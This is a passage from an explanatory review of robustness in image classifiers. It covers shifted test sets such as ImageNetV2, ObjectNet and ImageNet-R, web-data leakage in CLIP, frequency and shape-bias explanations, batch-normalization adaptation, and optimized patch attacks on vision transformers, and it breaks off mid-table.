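Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, applied the idea to object detection. They took EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on the 80 classes of COCO, and ran it on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs. They looked for boxes that the detector predicted with more than 80% confidence but that either gave a real object the wrong name or matched no labelled object. The detector made at least one such mistake on 43,860 photographs, about 2% of the collection.

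Many of those apparent mistakes could have come from faulty or missing labels in OpenImages, so five people checked each image. They also rejected objects that were blurred, partly hidden or only depicted, for instance on a billboard. Annotators then marked all 9,943 objects belonging to COCO classes in the remaining 7,934 images. The detector often mistook an object for something that looks similar, such as a shark for an aeroplane, a coin for a clock or a moth for an umbrella.

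The table gives average precision. In the last column, a box drawn around an object outside the 80 classes doesn't count as a false alarm.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Same, unknown objects not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
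| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost about 40 points, or 74.5% of its COCO score. Excluding the unknown objects restores 13 of them. So roughly a third of the loss comes from confidently labeling objects that belong to none of its classes, and most of the rest comes from errors on classes it had learned.

Lau and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors are not more robust. The table only partly supports this, because the set consists of images that EfficientDet-D7 got wrong, and the smaller EfficientDet-D4 beat it on them. Surprisingly, with unknown objects left out, Faster R-CNN did slightly better on this set than on COCO, probably in part because the pictures are simpler, with an average of 1.25 labelled objects each against about seven in COCO. Lau and colleagues also chose not to search for objects that the detector missed, since such misses are common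 in crowded scenes, although for a car, missing a pedestrian is probably worse than mislabelling one.

### Test sets built without a reference model

Other test sets change something about the pictures without selecting the ones that models get wrong. ImageNetV2 changes the least. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to match the original dataset by repeating its collection process, with Flickr photographs from a similar period and the same instructions to paid online workers. They gathered 10,000 new images, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, for example, went from 78.3% to 67.0%.

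Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones on the new test images, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years, since the newest models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because they could almost recover the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images. A later analysis attributes much of the drop to statistical bias in how they selected the images, and estimates a corrected drop of 3.6 points.

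Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to vary an object's rotation, its location and the camera's viewpoint. They had 5,982 online workers photograph household objects at home. Each worker's phone showed a randomly chosen combination of one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints. A chair might lie on its back on a bathroom floor, for example. The final set has 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

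On those 113 classes, the accuracy of six networks from 2012 to 2018 fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. ResNet-152 got 29% right, while seven people averaged about 95% in a preliminary test. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between viewpoints and 20 between rotations. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each class, with only about 160 images per class. But accuracy returned nearly to its usual level when they kept only the favourable conditions, as one would expect if the unusual poses and places caused most of the drop.

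*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the original ObjectNet tests should have cropped each picture to the object, rather than giving whole cluttered scenes to models meant to name a single object. Clutter is unlikely to explain all of the drop in accuracy, since most of the objects are near the centre of the picture and in full view. Taori and colleagues also note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for doubtful labels.

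ImageNet-R changes the style of the picture. To build it, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (*The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020) collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

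The same paper includes a test closer to everyday use, in which networks learned to recognize types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Their error rate changed little on pictures from a different year or an older camera, but roughly doubled on French shopfronts.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot models' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary images, the points often fall close to a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models. For 219 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation after both axes were rescaled to stretch the ends of the range. They found similar lines for satellite images from later years and for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Changing a model's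 size, training time or amount of training data usually changed both accuracies but kept the model close to the line.

So a model with higher accuracy on shifted images may simply be a better model all round. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the distance above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary images, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on shifted ones, and $\beta$ the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from $\text{acc}_1$. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues give the line as new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2, in percent. If a model scores 80% on the original images and 72% on the new ones, the line predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 3.4 points. If a second model scores 86% and 74%, the line predicts 75.3%, so its effective robustness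 is −1.3 points, even though it gets more of the new images right than the first.

An engineer choosing between these two for the new images should still take the second. Effective robustness helps show whether a method adds something beyond general accuracy, but a high value alone doesn't make a model worth using. A smaller gap can also mislead. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, training against worst-case perturbations narrowed ResNet-50's gap in error between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points. But both errors rose, to 25.1% on photographs and 68.6% on renditions, and the gap narrowed because the error on photographs rose more.

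The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is only an empirical pattern, and it sometimes fails. In one dataset of tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, the shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies on the new one ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Ordinary test accuracy would have been nearly useless to a hospital choosing among these models. The pattern also fails under Gaussian noise.

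Robustness to one kind of shift does not imply robustness to another. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness to simulated corruptions like those of ImageNet-C correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Only training on much more varied data helped on several natural shifts. Even this added only a point or two on ImageNetV2, and one network with 300 million training images gained nothing. On ImageNet-R, however, extra data lifted some models as much as 29 points above the line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this may be because the extra images came from places like Instagram, where people post many drawings and cartoons like those in ImageNet-R.

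### Do web-trained models generalize, or have they seen it before?

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the phrase that best matches it, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. A small version gets 63.4% of standard ImageNet photographs right, well below ResNet-50, but it gets 69.2% on ImageNet-R, where ResNet-50 gets 36.1%.

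Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether lookalikes in the training data explain how well CLIP generalizes. They had reason to suspect this because about 3% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet classes, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M got up to 69% of the duplicated sketches right, but only 35% of the sketches without a similar counterpart.

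For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the test image than that picture. This left the web collection no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. They trained one CLIP model on the full data (about 200 million deduplicated web images plus ImageNet) and another on the same data without the 12 million deleted images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

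| Test set | Full data | Lookalikes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard) | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| ObjectNet | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2 | 44.1 |

CLIP's losses are small. A network trained on ImageNet alone that matched CLIP's accuracy on standard photographs would get about 14% on the sketches. Lookalikes therefore explain some of CLIP's advantage, but most of it must come from something else in the data.

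A year later, some of the same researchers found a gap in that argument. Deleting lookalikes of a test sketch of a dog removes similar dog sketches but leaves sketches of cats, cars and teapots. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 6.4% of the cleaned collection, or 12 million images, were still sketches or other renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these did much worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains.

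The results of the two experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. CLIP can recognize many renditions without close lookalikes in its training data, so it relies on more than memory of near-copies. But less similar sketches of dogs could have remained in the first experiment's data, so it doesn't show whether CLIP could recognize a sketched dog after training only on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. CLIP does much worse with a style it has never seen. Still, "illusion" is too strong a word, since the later paper also finds that training on photographs gives some ability to recognize renditions, and training on renditions gives some ability to recognize photographs. But the high scores on ImageNet-R depend heavily on renditions in the training data, and ImageNet-R was meant to test how well models do without them.

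This objection is much weaker for the other sets. The web collection is not noticeably more similar to ImageNet-A, ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 than ImageNet is, and deleting lookalikes hardly changed scores on those sets. They also have no single style that one could remove from the training data. CLIP's 44% on ObjectNet, compared with 29% for ResNet-152, is therefore better evidence of general progress than its much higher score on renditions. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model, so they could have missed lookalikes that a person would recognize but CLIP scored as dissimilar.

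*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that leakage from training data often compromises tests of large web-trained models, and calls for harder tests with images that these models are unlikely to have been trained on.

The amount of training data explains less of a model's robustness than one might expect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on six kinds of change, including the renditions of ImageNet-R, simulated corruptions, geometric masks and pasted objects. It measured how often a change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on a carefully selected collection of images, did best, with an average of 10.3%. Google's SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as many images, and most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training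 sets would predict. Larger models also failed less often, so the CLIP scores in the table, which come from a small version, understate what web-trained models can do.

An average of 10.3% over six kinds of change doesn't establish that ImageNet-R is solved, because the failure rate on renditions alone could be much higher. On ImageNet-A, models clearly no longer fail almost completely, as they did in 2019, since OpenAI's small CLIP already got 31.4% right. A model with the same design, trained on a similar number of images from LAION-400M, got only 21.6%, although the two were almost equal on standard photographs. Training a model to resist worst-case perturbations does not seem to help with such pictures. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on difficult natural images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and in most cases the versions trained this way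 did worse than plain CLIP.

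## Why do corruptions that people see through mislead models?

A grainy photograph of a dog still shows its outline, its ears and most of its markings, so a person can easily recognize the dog. A model can fail on the same photograph if its answer depends on details that the grain has destroyed. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, suggest that models lack robustness simply because ordinary training does not reward it. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns that noise or fog would destroy. They cite an artificial example in which each picture of a handwritten digit contains an extra pixel whose position indicates the digit. A model trained on these pictures does badly when the pixel is removed.

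Real photographs have no such pixel, and researchers disagree about which fragile patterns models use instead.

### Fine and coarse detail

Brightness changes slowly across a clear sky and quickly across gravel. Slow changes are called low spatial frequencies and quick ones high spatial frequencies. For example, a row of eight pixels with brightness 60, 40, 60, 40, 160, 140, 160, 140 is the sum of a slow pattern (four pixels at 50, then four at 150) and a fast one (+10, −10, repeated). Averaging the pixels in consecutive pairs removes the fast pattern and leaves the slow one. The Fourier transform similarly splits a whole image into striped wave patterns that add up to it, each with its own width, direction and strength.

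Most of a natural photograph's content is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it stands out most in the fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the coarse pattern.

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with most of the frequencies removed. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. When only the highest were left, people could see almost nothing, but accuracy was about 50%. Detail that is nearly invisible to people therefore predicts the label well, and a network trained on clean photographs will tend to use it.

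To find which frequencies cause a network to make errors, researchers added one wave pattern at a time, at a fixed strength, to test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They recorded the error rate for each pattern. An ordinary network made many errors for all but the lowest-frequency patterns. Training on images with added Gaussian noise made networks much more robust to high-frequency patterns but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, training on worst-case perturbations had the same effect.

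The same trade-off appears with simulated corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained with Gaussian noise | Trained with worst-case perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 |
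| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 |
| Average of 15 types | 77 | 83 | 81 |

Training with noise and training with worst-case perturbations (adversarial training) both raise average accuracy, but they nearly triple the error rate in fog. If the ordinary network's mean corruption error is set to 100, noise training lowers it only slightly, to 98, and adversarial training raises it to 108. Accuracy improves a lot on frosted-glass blur but drops slightly on motion blur.

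The frequency explanation accounts for this pattern fairly well. A network trained with noise learns to do without fine detail, so it depends more on the coarse patterns that fog distorts. But the explanation failed a direct test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that had the same frequency content as fog. This should have helped in fog if frequency were all that mattered, but accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse detail, because photographs contain so much more coarse detail.

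Worst-case perturbations don't follow a simple frequency rule either. Those that fool an ordinary network have more high-frequency content than natural images, but those that fool an adversarially trained network do not. An ordinary network is also fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker would still have many frequencies to use if fine detail were filtered out.

A model that depends on a narrow set of frequencies can still do well on corrupted images. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that are enough for a network to recognize a class. ResNet-18 recognized 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures kept only the selected frequencies. Classes with such shortcuts did worse than other classes on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, but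 better on ImageNet-C. They were also easier on clean photographs, so this doesn't prove that shortcuts protect against corruption. Still, the model with the most shortcuts, a small transformer, scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50, which was about equally accurate on clean images.

### Texture and shape

Much of an image's fine detail is texture, such as fur, bark or brickwork. Noise and compression disturb texture but leave an object's outline visible. A network that identifies cats by their fur could therefore fail on an image in which a person would still recognize the cat by its outline.

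Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which the two cues conflict, for instance a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. The shape bias is the share of answers that go by shape, leaving out answers that match neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

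People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. One reason for the gap is that a network can do well on ImageNet with little use of shape. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to every distortion they tried except blur. They took this as evidence that relying on shape makes a network robust.

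But repainting also exposes a network to far more variety in colour and surface, which could help on its own. To separate these explanations, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained networks on edge drawings, which keep the shape and remove the texture without adding variety of style. The table shows six versions of ResNet-18, trained on 20 ImageNet classes. All six also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The middle columns count answers on 100 images with conflicting shape and texture cues.

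| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge drawings quadrupled shape answers and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers, after the one trained on photographs alone. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. Their experiment is much better evidence than the original correlation because it changes shape bias without changing style.

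*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. The networks were tested on ordinary photographs, corrupted or naturally difficult images, renditions such as sketches, and worst-case attacks. No single bias predicted how well a network would do across all four. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs, and a preference for low frequencies was associated with robustness to attacks but with little else.

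A preference for high frequencies, by contrast, correlated with better results on everything except attacks, which counts against the idea that fine detail makes models fragile. The effect levelled off, though, and even the network that used high frequencies best recognized only 9% of images from them alone. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition, which is wider for networks than for people. A narrow range doesn't guarantee good generalization, but they think it may be necessary.

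These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. A bias could still matter in combination with others, but the study rules out using shape bias, or any other bias it measured, as a stand-in for robustness.

It is also doubtful that networks prefer texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the cue-conflict images fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more weight. The human participants also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) has examples in which the supposed texture contains recognizable outlines of the object it came from.

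Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall shape but leaves many parts whole, while a six-by-six grid breaks up the parts too. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

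| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95 | 96 | 76 |

They conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape, the edges and parts within a small area. The comparison between columns is less secure than they suggest. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape, so the shuffled images had lost more. Comparing models within a column is safer because all the models were tested on the same change. In that comparison, better training brought the same ResNet-50 much closer to people, so its weakness was not built into the design.

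### Averages stored from clean images

Many convolutional networks contain a step that assumes new images will resemble the training images. Each filter produces a number at every position in the image, and batch normalization puts these numbers on a common scale by subtracting their mean $\mu$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch of images it is processing. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the whole training set, which usually consists of clean photographs.

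Suppose a filter that responds to edges has a mean output of 10 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 4. Noise creates many tiny edges, which might raise the mean to 22 and the standard deviation to 8.

| | Blank wall | Edge of a door |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the clean image | 6 | 18 |
| Normalized with the stored values (10 and 4) | −1 | 2 |
| Output on the noisy image | 14 | 38 |
| Normalized with the stored values (10 and 4) | 1 | 7 |
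| Normalized with the noisy values (22 and 8) | −1 | 2 |

If the next layer treats any output above 0.5 as an edge, the noisy wall now counts as one. But the door's output is still much higher than the wall's, and updating the two stored values restores the original result exactly. Real noise is less regular, so an update would recover only part of what was lost.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, did this with real networks, recomputing the means and standard deviations from corrupted images without using labels or changing any other part of the network. ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and eight images at a time were enough for most of that gain. Nearly all of the 25 networks in a standard software library improved, typically by about ten points. *Revisiting Batch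 Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports the same effect.

In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, correcting the mismatch raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%. Its accuracy on clean images is about 76%, so the correction recovered a little under a third of the loss. These figures don't support their claim that the mismatch explains most of the damage. The rest of the loss must come from information that the corruption destroyed or from distortions that two numbers per filter can't describe.

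Batch normalization isn't the root cause either. Versions of ResNet-50 without it had mean corruption errors of about 72, which is better than the standard network's 76.7 but far worse than the 62.2 it reached with corrected batch normalization statistics. Schneider and colleagues think the versions without batch normalization suffer a similar shift, which is harder to correct because no layer stores it separately. The correction also stopped helping when each batch mixed different corruptions, and it did nothing for the unusual photographs of ImageNet-A, where the error stayed above 99%. The network fails on those photographs because of which features it learned, whereas under noise or blur many useful features are still present but on the wrong scale.

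Mummadi and colleagues found more evidence of this in a network that stores no such averages. They kept its filters fixed and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift each filter's normalized output, using images with one type of corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% under Gaussian blur and from 61% to 83% under speckle noise. These gains show that filters learned from clean photographs already pick up information that survives blur and noise, and that the network normally gives this information too little weight. They aren't a fair measure of robustness, because the network was trained on the same type of corruption it was tested on.

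### Robust and fragile features inside a network

If a network contains both robust and fragile features, it should be possible to find them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, score each feature by how much it changes relative to the change in the image:

$$D = \frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $h(x)$ is the corrupted image, and $z$ and $\hat z$ are the feature's values on the clean and corrupted images. A feature counts as robust if $D$ is below a chosen threshold. If the image changes by 0.2 and the feature by 0.1, $D$ is 0.5, so the feature is robust at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.4.

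In a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, the share of robust features fell steadily from the first layers to the last under both Gaussian noise and fog. Small disturbances near the input seem to grow as later layers combine them.

Yang and colleagues tested whether these features matter for the final answer by ranking those in the network's first stage by robustness. They kept either the more robust half or the less robust half, set the others to zero, and retrained the final classification step on clean images. Accuracy dropped less between clean and corrupted images with the more robust half, at every depth they checked. This is causal evidence because they intervened on the features directly. But a smaller drop can also come from lower accuracy on clean images, and a feature that never changes would get a perfect robustness score while being useless. When they favoured robust features during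 training, ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 72.4, and its clean accuracy fell by about a point.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, examines when the fragile features appear. It compares a network's internal responses to clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout training. In the first layers, the two responses were most similar early in training and then diverged, while deeper layers showed no such decline in similarity. Freezing the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training while the rest kept training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%.

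They interpret this as robust features emerging early and then fading, but one of their checks suggests a simpler explanation. With a ResNet-18 on 100 classes, they froze the first layers at various times from epoch 0, before any training, to epoch 40. Freezing earlier worked slightly better, and freezing at any of these times beat ordinary training. If untrained filters do as well as briefly trained ones, early training probably isn't building anything especially robust. More likely, long training on clean photographs tunes the first layers to details that corruptions destroy, which would fit Yin and colleagues' general explanation.

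Either way, the fading accounts for only a small part of the problem, since three points is small compared with the gap of more than 35 points between clean and corrupted accuracy. On street scenes photographed in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the method improved two segmentation models by only 0.1 and 0.7 points.

### Large current models

The mismatch in stored averages mostly affects older networks. Vision transformers normally compute their averages for each image instead of storing them. Even in networks with batch normalization, the mismatch can disappear with enough training data. When Schneider and colleagues updated the averages in networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the smaller network's mean corruption error barely changed (51.7 to 51.6) and the larger one's rose slightly (45.7 to 47.3). Those networks still made many errors on corrupted images, which the mismatch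 can't explain.

Dependence on local shape has also weakened. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled the tiles, CLIP kept almost exactly as much of its accuracy as people did, and training with text may be part of the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to the training of small vision models moved their answers from texture towards shape, though it used conflicting cues, a method with the problems that Burgert and colleagues describe. But the experiments with edge drawings give little reason to think that shape is what makes large models robust.

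The explanation that holds up best is the most general one, that networks learn whatever works on their training images. Images from the web include blurred and noisy pictures, so a feature that fails on them also lowers a model's accuracy during training. This would help explain why web-trained models cope better with familiar corruptions than with the distortions of LAION-C. The content of additional images should also matter more than their number, which fits the survey by Wang and colleagues. It found that larger models and datasets don't necessarily improve robustness, and that the gains are small for the extra computation.

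The frequency and feature-level findings are harder to extend to large transformers. Yin and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 networks and ResNet-50, and Yang and colleagues mapped robust features in a ResNet-18. A transformer with billions of parameters may also lose robust features with depth, but its attention mixes information between input patches at every layer, so the loss may not follow the same pattern.

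## What happens to an image classifier when only part of the image is corrupted?

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, so noise over half of a photograph may not change that answer if the clean half still shows what the object is. The effect depends largely on how the network combines the two halves. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, while a vision transformer computes how much weight to give each input patch for each image. Gu and colleagues compared the two designs by corrupting some of the patches in a transformer's grid and leaving the rest clean.

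### Corrupted squares and optimized squares

Training can affect such a comparison as much as design does. When Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one extra normalization technique, an optimized patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding a second technique raised the rate to 71.1% but hardly changed accuracy on clean images. For the main experiment, they therefore trained two pairs of networks on ImageNet with identical settings. One pair was DeiT-small, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 25 million. Their accuracies on clean images were 79.9% and 78.8%. The other pair, DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18, was smaller and less closely matched, with 5 and 12 million parameters and clean accuracies of 72.2% and 69.4%.

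For each pair they took 10,000 photographs that both networks classified correctly. They picked *n* of the 196 input patches in each photograph at random and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to them, one type at a time, at severity 5. Their measure is the fooling rate:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{Q}{P}$$

$P$ is the number of images that both networks classify correctly when clean, and $Q$ is the number of those that a network gets wrong after the change. The table gives fooling rates in percent, averaged over the 15 corruptions; lower is better.

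| Corrupted patches | Share of image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 | 49% | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 | 82% | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 | 100% | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

Both designs tolerate a good deal of scattered corruption. With about half the image corrupted, DeiT-small made only a fifth as many errors as with all of it corrupted, and ResNet-50 a little over a third. The transformer's advantage was also largest at that point, where ResNet-50 made 2.5 times as many errors as DeiT-small. With every patch corrupted, ResNet-50 made only 1.3 times as many. The smaller pair of models shows the same pattern (2.2 and 1.1 times). So the transformers' advantage seems to come mostly from using the clean patches better, and much less from handling corrupted ones better.

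Gu and colleagues then replaced the natural corruption with an attack. They filled an input patch with random noise and adjusted its pixels over up to 10,000 steps to lower the probability of the correct class. They used the network's internals to guide the adjustments and let the pixels take any value.

| Optimized patches | Share of image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
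| 1 | 0.5% | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

The transformers do worse against patches optimized to fool the network. One such patch fooled DeiT-small more often than severe corruption of the entire image did, whereas four naturally corrupted patches barely affected any of the networks. *Patch-Fool* (2022) independently found DeiT models more vulnerable than ResNets to optimized patches.

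However, one of these patches made for one photograph fooled DeiT-small on only 2.1% of other photographs, so the attack figures apply to an attacker who can run a new search for every image. This matters when comparing the harm the two kinds of change do in practice. Much of the patches' power also comes from being able to use any pixel value. When Gu and colleagues limited the change in each value to at most 8 out of 255, one patch fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%.

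### How attention could produce both results

Gu and colleagues attribute both the transformers' strength and their weakness to attention. In each layer, attention updates the numbers for patch $i$ as follows:

$$x_i^{l} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j^{l-1}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik})}$$

The network compares two lists of numbers, a query from patch $i$ and a key from patch $j$, to compute the score $Z_{ij}$, which measures how well they match. The softmax formula on the right turns the scores into the weights $\alpha_{ij}$.

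For example, an image of a dog could be divided into just four patches, showing the face, the body, grass and sky, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 when the image is clean. Noise over the body might lower that patch's score to −1, while an attacker who controls the same patch might raise it to 6.

| | Face | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, clean image | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
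| Weights, noise on the body patch | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weights, optimized body patch | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If noise lowers the body patch's score, the patch can lose at most its 0.22 share of the softmax weight. That weight goes to the other patches, mostly the face, so the classifier's answer is likely to stay the same. Raising the score can shift the weights much more because softmax is exponential. Five extra points multiply the body's term by about 148, which leaves almost no weight for the face. Ordinary noise is unlikely to raise the score that much, but an optimizer can search for a change that does.

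A single patch can draw attention from nearly every other patch at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) report in *Give Me Your Attention* that queries in trained transformers tend to lie close together, with the keys in a separate, distant cluster. An attacker who moves one key towards the queries makes it the best match for most of them. The paper's attack raises the attention scores directly, and patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of some vision transformers to 0%.

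A ResNet's filters are fixed after training, so one patch can't take over its weights in this way. Gu and colleagues found that optimized patches did the most damage to ResNets when placed near the centre of the image, even if the object was in a corner. This is probably because central pixels feed into more of the network's later values. Position made little difference for the DeiT models.

### Smoothed Attention and its cost

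If the trouble is that one patch can take nearly all the weight, an obvious remedy is to make the weights more even. Gu and colleagues' method, Smoothed Attention, divides every score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

In the example of the dog, a temperature of 2 has these effects:

| Weight on | Ordinary attention | Smoothed, $T=2$ |
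|---|---|---|
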